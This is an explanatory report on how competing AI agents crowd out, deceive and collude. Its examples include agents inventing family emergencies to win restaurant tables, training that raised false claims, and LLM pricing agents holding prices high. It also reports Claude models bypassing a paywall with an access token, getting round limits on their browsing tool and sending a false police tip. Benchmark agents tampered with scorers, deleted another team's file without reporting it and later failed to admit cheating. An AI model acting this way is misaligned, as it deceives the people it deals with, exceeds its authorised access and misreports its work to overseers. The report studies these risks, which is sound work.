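Mori and Johnson had groups of three or four language models play a version of the El Farol game, in which a bar had room for only one or two of them, for 30 to 100 rounds. They compared smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) with larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). In each round, an agent chose to go to the bar or stay home. It gained a point if it went and there was room, or if it stayed home and the bar was too full. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents could not communicate, but they knew the number of players, the bar's capacity and the attendance in the last five to ten rounds. Most also had a personality,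 such as cautious or optimistic, written into their prompts.

If four agents each decided by coin flip whether to go to a bar with room for two, they would overfill it 31% of the time. The smaller models overfilled it in 53.8% of rounds and the larger ones in 72.5%. Overcrowding was milder in an earlier experiment, *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), which let 20 agents talk to each other. Mori and Johnson report that its attendance fluctuated slightly above the limit.

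The payoffs explain much of the overcrowding. If the other three agents flip coins, an agent that goes wins half the time, while one that stays home wins only one time in eight, so each agent has a reason to go more often. When all four go about 65% of the time, going and staying home win equally often, and no agent gains by changing. This Nash equilibrium overfills the bar in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to what game theory predicts for self-interested players, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

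Even the gap between larger and smaller models is uncertain, because the 43 runs differed in personalities and other settings as well as model size. Mori and Johnson acknowledge this and give no margins of error.

Mori and Johnson also used a statistical method to sort the 154 agents into three groups by behaviour.

| Group | Share of agents | Went | Went when the bar was too full | Longest run without a place |
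|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opportunistic** | 48.1% | 84.5% of rounds | 73.7% of rounds | 35 rounds |
| **Aggressive** | 27.3% | 58.6% of rounds | 20.6% of rounds | 11 rounds |
| **Conservative** | 24.7% | 20.0% of rounds | 18.3% of rounds | 74 rounds |

The names are a little confusing, since the "opportunistic" agents went most often. They mostly crowded each other out. The "conservative" agents rarely got in because they rarely tried. No group behaved like the coin-flippers, who go at a steady rate that matches the capacity.

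These groups and the overload figures can't describe the same runs. Mori and Johnson put 19 of the 20 large-model agents from one set of four-player runs in the "aggressive" group, whose members went to an overfull bar in about 21% of rounds. But it takes at least three of the four agents to overfill a bar with room for two. If the bar was overfull in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must have gone to an overfull bar in at least 54% of all rounds.

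### Seven small models and one to six places

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for scarce places and varied the number of places from one to six. The agents ran on six small language models, with GPT-2 used twice. Johnson repeated each 500-round experiment with 20 random starting points.

Each agent's model received a list of digits showing how many agents had tried in recent rounds and predicted the next digit, without reasoning about the game. Ordinary code then added up the probabilities of all the numbers within capacity. If the total was 70%, an agent that fully trusted its model tried with a probability of 70%, one that fully opposed its model tried with a probability of 30%, and the others fell in between. The scoring was the same as in the bar game.

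Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

- identical agents that never change
- identical agents that learn, by adjusting how far they trust their model's forecast
- agents with different models that never change
- agents with different models that learn
- agents with different models that learn and also form groups with others like themselves

With fewer than four places, overload was lowest among identical agents that never change and highest among identical agents that learn. With four or more places, learning agents with different models did best, and overload almost disappeared. The order reversed when there were about half as many places as agents, and Johnson found the same turning point with 11 and 15 agents.

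Agents that could form groups usually split into three that followed their forecasts, three that did the opposite and one on its own. Three agents trying to enter together overload a system with two places but fit easily into one with four. Grouping still helped when places were scarce, because without it all seven agents might move together. With two places, grouping cut overload by 11.9 percentage points compared with agents that learned separately. When places were plentiful, grouping made overload slightly worse.

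Two features of the design weaken the practical lesson. For the simplest level, Johnson calculated what would happen if each agent independently flipped a coin weighted to match the capacity, rather than running identical models. He advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging points to give the cars identical cheap software, but this works only if the software makes the same kind of independent random choice. The agents that shared an identifier in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues were identical too, and they moved together. When places were plentiful, overload was low, but only about three or four agents tried on average, so two or three of six places went unused.

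Johnson's most striking result is that some agents won often even though the system usually failed. With one place and agents that formed groups, the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. An agent could get the place only in a round without overload, and at most 8.5% of rounds were like that, so in at least 75.7% of all rounds these agents won by staying away while too many others tried. Those wins saved them a failed attempt but did not get them the place.

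GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far weaker than the models behind personal agents. Johnson chose small models to represent cheap devices that work without an internet connection, such as hospital monitors that share a wireless channel. The experiment is useful evidence about groups of simple forecasters, but weak evidence about how agents that can read a booking page and reason about their rivals would behave.

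### Does variety cure collisions?

Having people use agents from many providers may only partly solve the problem of copies of one model colliding. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, pairs of different models matched less often than pairs of copies, but still more often than people did.

Models from rival companies can also arrive at the same rule. When Ezaki and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini models the same identifiers, the two companies' models made the same choice in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with 53% if they had chosen independently. GPT-5.4 mini, also from OpenAI, tended to follow a different rule, joining when the identifier was divisible by three. The company that made an agent is therefore a poor guide to which other agents it will collide with. Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that mixed different models, so the effect in such groups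 is still an inference.

Johnson found that when places were scarce, different models did worse than independent coin flips but better than identical agents that learned. Variety seems to help when agents would otherwise make the same choice, but it seems to do harm when it replaces choices that were already independent.

Variety also does not correct the total number of agents that try. In one part of Mori and Johnson's study, three agents with the same personality competed for one place at a bar. Three cautious agents overfilled the bar in 25% of rounds, about as often as agents deciding by well-weighted coin flips would, while three optimists did so in 89%. The cautious agents were as similar to each other as the optimists were, but they did better because they tried less often.

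Variety among models only partly prevents collisions. If ten agents run different models with unrelated favourite half-hours, they fill about 6.5 of the ten tables on average, no better than if they chose at random. With two models and five copies of each, they fill at most two. To fill all ten, the agents need a way to avoid each other, such as a platform that assigns tables or enough repeated encounters to learn to take turns. Such avoidance corresponds to a slightly negative correlation in the variance formula. For 100 agents, a correlation of −1/99 would make exactly ten try every time.

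### When the loser can try again

In the bar game, an agent that chooses badly must wait for the next round, but on a booking site it learns at once that a table is gone and can try another. If the ten agents choose at random, and the losers keep choosing among the tables that are left, they fill all ten tables after about 15 attempts. If they all run the same model and always pick the same remaining table, ten agents try for the first, nine for the second and so on, for a total of 55 attempts.

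Retrying thus fills most of the empty tables, but it adds requests. It also makes speed matter again, since the agent that retries first gets the best of the remaining hours. Internet software limits such pile-ups by making senders wait a random time before retrying. Where an answer takes a day, as when restaurant staff answer agents' enquiries by hand, there may be no time for a second try and the tables can stay empty.

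### Asking for more than a server can give

The agents in these examples would have avoided each other if they could have. Agents may also knowingly overload a resource because each gains by asking for more. Huang, Jiang and colleagues call this competitive resource overreach in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). They tested it with five agents that shared a server. The agents produced images, text, video, code and speech, and each did better work with more computing power.

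The server had 20 units of computing power per round, and each of the five agents could request between two and eight. If the requests totaled 20 or less, each agent received what it asked for. If they totaled more, the server divided 20 by the total, squared the result, and multiplied each request by it. When all five agents ask for four units, each gets four. When all five ask for eight, the total is 40, so each gets a quarter of its request, or two units, which is half of what it would get if they all asked for four.

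One agent still gains by asking for more. If four agents ask for four units and the fifth asks for eight, the fifth gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. Under this rule, an agent gets more computing power by making a larger request, whatever the others do, so the experiment is another prisoner's dilemma.

Huang and colleagues ran it for five rounds under each of three sets of instructions and repeated it three times. The instructions put the agents' own work first, put staying within the server's limit first, or listed both goals without ranking them. After each round, the agents saw how much the server had cut. Requests exceeded the limit under all three sets, and the loss was largest when the agents' own work came first. Some agents consistently refused to reduce their requests and left that to others.

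Better information would probably not have solved the problem, because the agents already knew the rule and saw the damage every round. Random choices probably would not have solved it either. Huang and colleagues suggest hard limits or other ways of coordinating the agents. A booking site would create a similar temptation if it let each agent hold several tables while the agent's owner decided, because an agent that held only one would leave more for its rivals and gain nothing itself.

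## From trying harder to breaking rules

The agents that overloaded the shared server stayed within its rules, since each was allowed to ask for up to eight units. An agent that wants a table can also lie to the restaurant, hold tables its owner doesn't need or tamper with other people's bookings. It has more reason to use these methods once every agent checks as fast and as often as its rivals, because it can then gain an advantage only by doing what the others won't. Some of these methods break a platform's terms or the law, such as New York's 2024 rules on booking bots, which Jackson discusses. Others, such as inventing a family emergency, break only the ordinary expectation that people tell the truth.

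### When a lie pays

Suppose ten agents write to a restaurant about one free table, worth $50 to each of their owners, and the staff pick a message at random. Each agent has a 10% chance, worth $5. All ten write politely and answer within seconds, so none can improve its chance that way. Then one of them falsely adds that its owner's father is dying and wants a last dinner there. If this makes the staff nine times as likely to pick that message as any other, its chance rises to 50%, worth $25, so the lie gains its owner $20 on average.

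If the other nine agents tell similar stories, each agent's chance returns to 10%, and the staff can no longer recognise a family whose story is true. An agent that stays honest while the rest lie has a chance of about 1%. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that led all hundred diners to get agents.

The usual economic account of cheating, which goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968, weighs the gain against the risk of getting caught. In this example, a lie pays if

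(1 − q)·p′V − qF > pV

where V is the value of the table, p is the chance of getting it honestly, p′ is the chance with the lie, q is the chance that the restaurant finds out and F is the penalty. A liar who is caught also loses the table. If the penalty is a ban that costs the owner $75, lying pays only while the chance of getting caught is below 20%. For a table worth $100, the limit rises to 32%. The most coveted restaurants therefore need the most checking, and they also receive the most messages.

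If the only penalty for lying is losing the table, lying is worthwhile until the chance of getting caught reaches 80%. Personal agents may be close to that case even on platforms that ban people, because the agent writes the message but the owner gets banned. If a provider trained its agent to complete bookings without accounting for later bans, the agent would behave as though F were zero. Its owner might not learn that it had lied about a dying father until the account stopped working.

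### Sabotage

A player in a contest can gain by doing better or by making the others do worse. The economist Edward Lazear analysed the second possibility in a 1989 article on pay within firms. If two employees compete for one promotion and the better performer gets it, spoiling a rival's work can help as much as improving one's own. A bigger gap between the winner's pay and the loser's makes both employees work harder, but it also gives them more reason to undermine each other. Lazear concluded that firms whose employees need to cooperate may do best with fairly equal pay.

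In the 1990s, football leagues raised the reward for a win from two points to three and left a draw at one. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta compared Spanish teams' league matches with their cup matches, where the incentives had not changed. Teams attacked more in the league, but they also committed more fouls and scored no more goals than before. In a laboratory tournament, Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch likewise found that a larger gap between prizes increased both effort and sabotage. Participants did less damage when the instructions used the word "sabotage" instead of a neutral term.

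Lazear's remedy has a drawback in a firm, because employees who have less to gain from promotion also produce less. In a contest for tables, the effort is mostly wasted, so reducing the advantage of winning would cut both the wasted effort and the sabotage.

Disabling a rival also gains an agent less when it has many rivals. If two agents want a table, disabling the other raises an agent's chance from 50% to 100%, a gain of $25. With ten agents, disabling one rival raises the saboteur's chance only from 10% to 11.1%, a gain of 56 cents, and the eight other agents gain just as much without doing anything. An agent also rarely knows who its rivals are. In a 2015 survey of the research, Subhasish Chowdhury and Oliver Gürtler noted that saboteurs mostly target the strongest contestants, which a booking agent couldn't identify. Attacks on particular rivals therefore seem unlikely when many agents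 compete.

An agent has more to gain from shutting out all its rivals at once, and the simplest way to do that is to hold the tables itself. Suppose 100 diners want to eat out on Saturday and the restaurants they like have 100 tables, one for each. If 50 of the diners' agents each book two tables so that their owners can decide on the day, the other 50 diners find nothing free.

On Saturday afternoon, the 50 agents cancel 50 bookings. If the restaurants can refill only half of those tables at short notice, 25 diners each miss a dinner worth $50, a total loss of $1,250, and the restaurants lose 25 sales. The 50 owners who had two tables gain only $500 if having a choice is worth $10 to each of them. Diners who found nothing free also have a reason to hold two tables next time, and each cancellation starts another race among agents that watch for one.

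### What restaurants have reported

Restaurants may already be receiving false claims of urgency. Ashwin Deshmukh, co-owner of the Manhattan bistro Jean's, told Grub Street about AI-written e-mails "trying to pick at our empathy". Barmann relays the example of a request to change a booking for six "because someone is dying". Deshmukh doesn't say how the restaurant knew that AI had written such messages, or whether anyone checked the stories. Some of them may be true. A person could also have made up the story and asked a chatbot only to write it out.

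Even so, an agent makes such stories easier to tell. A person who lies to a restaurant has to think of something plausible and may feel embarrassed on the phone. An agent could send a different sad story to each of fifty restaurants without its owner reading any of them.

Reports of hoarding are less direct. The Golden Steer's co-owner complained about cancellations, which could come from agents booking several tables and keeping one. They could also come from agents misunderstanding their owners, or from people valuing a booking less because it took them no effort. A single restaurant can't easily tell which, because it doesn't know what else the customer has booked that evening. A platform that serves many restaurants could count overlapping bookings under the same name.

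The wrong party sizes are just as ambiguous. When an agent books a table for five and only two people come, the restaurant loses three covers whatever the reason. The agent may have made a mistake, but if it was told to find any table on Saturday and only large ones were left, it also had a reason to ask for five places.

Customers also fight cancellation fees. According to Barmann, some restaurants that try to charge them receive e-mails several pages long, written as if by a lawyer, that question whether the fee is legal and demand a refund. A restaurant may prefer to refund $50 rather than spend an hour replying. In the formula above, such refunds reduce F, which makes hoarding and lying more profitable.

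None of the restaurateurs Barmann quotes describes an agent cancelling or altering someone else's booking, and at least one agent answered honestly when asked whether it was a bot. Faisal (2026), in *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*, reports that Dave Strauss, co-owner of Bouchon Racine, put the question to a very human-sounding caller, which replied, "Yes this is an AI booking process". Strauss told it never to call again. The agent apparently didn't disclose this until he asked, so restaurants that don't ask may never learn that a caller is an AI.

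### Moloch's bargain

An agent may also learn to deceive without anyone telling it to or wanting it to. Suppose 1% of an agent's messages to restaurants contain an invented emergency, and these messages succeed twice as often as the others. If the provider trains the agent to imitate its successful messages, the odds of an invented emergency double with each round of training. After five rounds, 24% of messages contain one, possibly without anyone at the company noticing.

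El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for this effect in three simulated markets. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander in which the god Moloch symbolizes competition where everyone gives up something they value to keep up. A language model wrote sales pitches for real electronics from their Amazon descriptions in the first market, campaign statements for US congressional candidates from their biographies in the second, and social media posts about news articles in the third.

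The audience was simulated as well, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini playing 20 people. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions of its text, and each person chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the version the majority chose. In a second training method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of the two versions. Throughout, the model's instructions were to stick to the facts.

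El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new items in each market and had GPT-4o look for false claims. The table shows the results for the two models they used, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, after training with text feedback. A model that had learned nothing would win half its contests against its untrained version.

| Market | Model | Contests won after training | False claims before | False claims after |
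|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales** | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections** | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections** | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media** | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media** | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. For example, one pitch for a watch case began to advertise "soft and flexible silicone material", though the product description did not mention silicone. Populist language in the campaign statements rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

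The increases are small in absolute terms. In sales, Llama went from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. El and Zou repeated the search for false claims three times but don't report repeating the training, so their margins of error don't cover any variation between training runs. Their summary also pairs figures from different training methods or models. It sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deception by 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

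The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the imaginary people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies, populism and misleading sales pitches still increased on average. Average election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

Competition may not have caused the changes. During training, the model competed only against other versions of its own text, and El and Zou did not compare this with training by an audience that rated one text at a time, so the experiment is better evidence about rewarding whatever persuades people than about having rivals. Rivalry could still lead to the same training, because a provider whose agents lose tables to a competitor's has a strong reason to reward what works.

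The simulated customers could not check a pitch against the product description, so inventing details carried no risk. El and Zou point out that real people have other sources of information and may punish fabrications. Restaurant staff who hear about a dying father are more like the simulated customers, because they can't verify the story and would feel awful asking for proof.

El and Zou also tried to train one of OpenAI's models through its public training service. OpenAI automatically rejected the election material, but El and Zou found no comparable restrictions on training a model to sell things. There is no evidence that training one to persuade restaurants would have been blocked either.

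### What current models do without a rival

Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B are far smaller than the models that run personal agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, provides newer evidence about stronger models. It describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

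Claude Haiku 4.5 used an online form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page was about the murder. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

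Claude's instructions for that task prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. They did not mention forms, so typing a false story into a restaurant's enquiry form would have broken none of these rules, provided the story left out personal data. Providers deciding what to forbid should consider that a list of prohibited actions can always miss one.

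The case of the paid data is closer to a booking. Without permission from any human, Claude obtained an access token for a dashboard and used it to collect vote counts from Georgia that normally cost money. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*, reports that Claude neither saw nor changed voters' registration records. Claude got past a barrier to finishing its task, and a page marked "fully booked" or "members only" is a similar barrier for a booking agent.

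No other agent was competing for the vote counts, and the police form involved no prize. Agents can therefore break rules without a rival, though a rival could give them another reason to do so. The cases don't show how common such behaviour is, because Anthropic describes examples without giving the number of tasks in which Claude behaved properly.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

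| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 0.8% |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | 1.1% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 4.1% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | 8.0% |
| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen** | 18.6% |
| **Grok 4.7** | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Differences this large suggest that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models. InternetUA also mentions August research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If that applies to booking agents, a provider that rewards false emergencies might get an agent that is dishonest about other things too.

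In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This is the closest any of these tests comes to an agent taking someone else's place, though the agent was trying to free space rather than harm the other team.

Neither Anthropic nor Gray Swan tested agents competing for slots. Gray Swan's rates come from scenarios written to give an agent the opportunity to cheat, so they probably overstate how often it would cheat on a simple booking. A direct test would give agents the same booking task with and without rivals and compare how often they lied.

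Low rates of cheating may still matter when many agents compete, because a single agent's cheating can be enough to take the table. If ten agents each cheated 0.8% of the time, independently of each other, at least one would cheat in about 8% of contests. At a rate of 4.1%, at least one would cheat in about a third of contests, and at 8%, in more than half. The honest agents' owners would lose those tables more often than chance alone would explain, and they would have no way of knowing why.

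Better models will not necessarily solve the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability tests (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). CyberScoop reports that more capable models were neither more nor less prone to it, and the institute's researchers suspect that training is the cause. The models often failed to admit that they had cheated, and when a user challenged them, fewer than half said that it had been wrong. An owner who asks an agent how it got the table may therefore not get a true answer.

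## Holding back together: turn-taking, cooperation and collusion

The 100 diners in the raffle for ten tables spend $472 between them, and the restaurant serves no extra dinners as a result. If each agent made one attempt and then stopped, the same ten tables would still go to diners at random, and the diners would keep almost the whole $500. They could also take turns, with ten of them dining each Saturday and everybody getting a table every tenth week. Either way, each agent has to pass up attempts that would help its own owner.

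Joint restraint has a bad reputation because businesses mostly use it to raise prices. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to charge $5 for a loaf instead of $3, they gain $2 on every loaf they still sell, and their customers lose the same $2. Some people also stop buying bread, so the town ends up with less of it. But when diners hold back together, the number of tables stays the same and they avoid wasted effort. The platform also saves money because it answers 100 requests instead of 47,000.

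Collusion is joint restraint or coordination among competitors that benefits them at the expense of outsiders. Diners who hold back together are colluding if someone was earning money from their effort. When the platform charged 49 cents per attempt, it took in $463. If the diners agreed to make one attempt each, it would take in $49, and nearly all of their savings would come out of the platform's income.

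People outside the group can lose as well. Suppose 60 of the 100 diners use the same provider, whose agents are fast enough to take all ten tables every week and share them out in rotation. Each of the 60 dines every sixth week, which is worth $8.33 a week on average. The other 40 get nothing, whereas each would have gained $5 a week if everyone had held back. Together they lose $200 a week to the group, even though the group wastes very little.

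### When next week counts for enough

Suppose the same 100 diners want the same ten tables every week. Restraint is worth $5 a week to each of them. A diner who makes 100 one-cent attempts while everyone else makes one almost certainly gets a table, and so gains nearly $50 that week. But if the others respond by abandoning restraint for good, the contest resumes the following week and leaves each diner only 28 cents a week.

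Game theorists call this a repeated game. Its outcome depends on how much the players care about the future, so let δ be the value today of a dollar that arrives next week. Holding back every week is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² and so on, which adds up to 5/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth 50 now and 0.28 in each later week, or 50 + 0.28δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

δ ≥ (50 − 5)/(50 − 0.28) ≈ 0.905

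Hardly anyone is impatient enough to value a dinner next week a tenth less than one tonight, but δ also includes the chance that the diner will still be competing next week. If one diner in ten loses interest or leaves town each week, δ cannot exceed 0.9, and restraint fails. A value of 0.905 corresponds to staying in the group for about ten and a half weeks on average. Somebody who wants a table for a wedding anniversary needs it only once, so the threat of a contest next week does not deter them.

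Larger groups need more patience, because each member's share of the tables shrinks while the reward for defecting stays at about $50.

| Group | Weekly gain from restraint | Weekly gain in the contest | Lowest δ that works | Average stay this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 diners, 1 table** | $25 | $12.50 | 0.667 | 3 weeks |
| **100 diners, 10 tables** | $5 | $0.28 | 0.905 | 10.5 weeks |
| **200 diners, 10 tables** | $2.50 | $0.07 | 0.951 | 20.5 weeks |
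| **1,000 diners, 10 tables** | $0.50 | under 1 cent | 0.990 | 100 weeks |

These figures assume that everyone notices a defection at once, which is optimistic. In the group of 100, a diner who holds back has a 10% chance of a table each week if everyone else holds back too, and about a 9.1% chance if one other diner cheats. It would take roughly 80 years of Saturdays to tell that difference from bad luck. If the cheating goes unnoticed for four weeks, the lowest workable δ rises from 0.905 to 0.975.

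Even when the group finds out, its only punishment is to reopen the contest, which costs each of the 99 honest diners $4.72 a week. They therefore have a good reason to forgive, and a diner who expects forgiveness has little to fear. Excluding only the cheat would be cheaper, but the cheat can come back under another e-mail address.

Turn-taking makes cheating easier to spot, provided that the members can see who dined. It also requires slightly more patience (a δ of about 0.933) than drawing lots, because the diner who ate last week is the most tempted to jump the queue, with another nine weeks to wait. Either arrangement can unravel if everybody knows when it will end. If the restaurant is closing in June, nobody has a reason to hold back in the final week. Holding back the week before then can't preserve any later cooperation, so nobody has a reason to do that either, and the same reasoning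 applies to every earlier week.

### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Shops that sell the same thing can hold back together much more easily than diners can. There are usually few of them, they can see each other's prices, and they expect to still be competing next month. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple programs could arrive at high prices without instructions to cooperate.

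Their programs used Q-learning, which estimates how much profit each price will eventually bring in each situation and improves the estimates by trial and error. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and this punishment faded over several rounds. This resembles the threat that sustains the diners' agreement, except that the punishment is temporary.

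Critics doubted that this would happen in real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and at one price change a day, even 100,000 rounds would take 274 years. A competitor could also exploit a program that was still learning or had learned a fixed habit. Some later research, reviewed by Hadfield and Koh, offers a less sinister explanation for the high prices. The programs may discard some low prices before trying them properly, and so never discover that undercutting would be profitable.

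Language models remove the need for training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in charge of prices in the market that Calvano and his colleagues had used. Each run lasted 300 rounds. After every round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. Each agent was told to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that it should cooperate, retaliate or avoid a price war. The two could not message each other.

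A unit costs $1 to make in this market. Two firms competing in the ordinary way would each charge about $1.47, while a single owner of both would charge about $1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the agents 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. One version included a warning not to "take actions which undermine profitability", and the other included a note that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. The agents quickly went above the competitive price under both versions, but the warning about profitability raised prices further, in some runs beyond $1.92, and brought profits close to the highest possible level.

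Fish and colleagues also looked in the agents' notes for a reason for their pricing. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether the notes affected prices, they restarted runs from an early round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". Prices were then substantially higher. In the ordinary runs, agents also tended to cut or raise their prices after a rival did the same.

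Two sellers need far less patience than 100 diners to keep cooperating. In this market, each firm earns about $22 a round at the competitive price and $34 if both charge $1.92. A firm that undercuts its rival earns the most by charging about $1.66, which brings in $41 a round until the rival responds. By the same formula as before, the high price holds as long as the firms value the next round at least 0.39 times as much as the present one, compared with 0.905 for the diners. The threshold is lower because the undercutting firm gains only $7, since some customers stay with the more expensive product, while a diner who defects goes from a tenth of a table to a whole one.

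In the August 2026 version of their article, Fish and colleagues report similar results with GPT-5.2, which reasons far better than GPT-4, the model they first used, and with firms that use different kinds of agents. Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory, including a study of German petrol stations. But Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) sees no consensus among researchers yet. Its *AI and collusion* (2026) cites work by Keppo and colleagues, also from 2026, in which collusion became less likely as the number and variety of agents grew. That result agrees with the repeated-game calculation and suggests that thousands of unrelated booking agents are unlikely to hold back spontaneously.

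### Agreeing to bid low

Agents that buy can similarly keep prices low. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid against each other for 300 rounds in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The agents bid nearly the full value of the item when their instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often, but often bid well below it when the instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments. If the item had been a restaurant table worth $50, the restaurant would have received about $49 under the first wording and $38.50 under the second.

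The auctions date from March 2024, and Fish and colleagues ran each wording only 12 times. Still, owners would naturally tell an agent not to overpay, and two agents with that instruction might keep a price down without any agreement between their owners.

People who deliberately hold back together form a bidding ring. Suppose three diners bid for a table that is worth $50, $45 and $30 to them, and the price rises until only one bidder is left. The first diner wins at $45. If the first two agree beforehand that the second will stay out, the price stops at $30, and they have $15 to divide. The first diner still gets the table, so the ring saves no effort and only moves that $15 from the restaurant to the two diners.

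A bidding ring has to decide who will win and how to reward the others. The economist John Asker studied eleven stamp dealers who held a private auction before each public one. The winner bid for the whole ring, and the others received a share of what the ring saved. In the 1950s, General Electric, Westinghouse and other American makers of electrical equipment took turns instead, rotating the lowest bid on some contracts according to a schedule known as the "phases of the moon".

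Competitors can also divide up a market so that they seldom meet. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models ran firms that sold several products. The firms came to specialise in different products without exchanging messages, though the models had a memory of previous rounds. Booking agents could in principle divide up restaurants or days of the week in the same way. This would prevent collisions and save attempts where booking is free, but in an auction it would leave each restaurant with one bidder.

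American law has long treated agreements among buyers as seriously as agreements among sellers, so a low price can also be evidence of a cartel. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against California sugar refiners who had agreed on what to pay farmers for beets, although the refiners' customers may not have paid more for sugar.

### A lake and a network

Restaurant tables are more like fish, pasture or bandwidth than like prices, because several users draw on one limited resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues described GovSim, a test in which agents share such a resource. Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then discuss it, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons remain, the fishery collapses.

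Suppose five agents share a stock of 100 tons of fish. If each catches 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 grow back to 100 by the next month, so each agent can take 120 tons over a year. If each catches 20 tons in the first month, no fish are left. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on this problem and on similar ones involving a pasture and pollution. Most models ruined the resource, and even the best kept it going for 12 months in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when they were prompted to think about what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

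These models date from 2024 or earlier, so today's agents may well manage the lake better. But they would find it harder to hold back when booking tables. A fishing agent that holds back has more fish to catch next month, but the same ten tables will be there next week whether or not a booking agent holds back, so its only reason to do so is to keep the other agents' goodwill. Cooperation was also easier in GovSim because there were just five agents, which could talk and see what the others had caught.

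Yao and colleagues' network game, in which agents bid for shares of a resource, is closer to a booking contest. The agents kept their bids low, but the prompt stated that everyone would gain from lower bids and advised agents to bid low as a signal, match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploited them. Agents given only a multi-round goal, without this advice, changed their bids slowly and cautiously. When the prompt omitted the number of rounds, their behaviour became unstable.

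In a second game, two agents also held back, cutting their output over several rounds. Each chose how much to produce, and each unit earned 15 minus the total output. In the Nash equilibrium, both produce 5 units and earn 25 each. If both produce 3.75, they earn about 28 each. The agents began at 5. One dropped to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75.

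Yao and colleagues then intervened by making one agent produce 5.625 units, the most profitable response to 3.75. The other agent raised its own output to 5. When the first agent dropped to 2.5 in the next round, the other immediately returned to 3.75. But cooperation broke down near the end. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in the ninth of ten rounds, and in the last round an agent maximised its own profit. This closely matches the theory about a known final week.

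Cooperation also broke down abruptly when one agent valued the good much more than the other. That is a problem for diners, who may want a table for very different reasons. This breakdown and the agents' failure when they saw only total bids suggest that language models can maintain restraint among a few similar players who watch each other. The crowd waiting for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib does not fit that description well.

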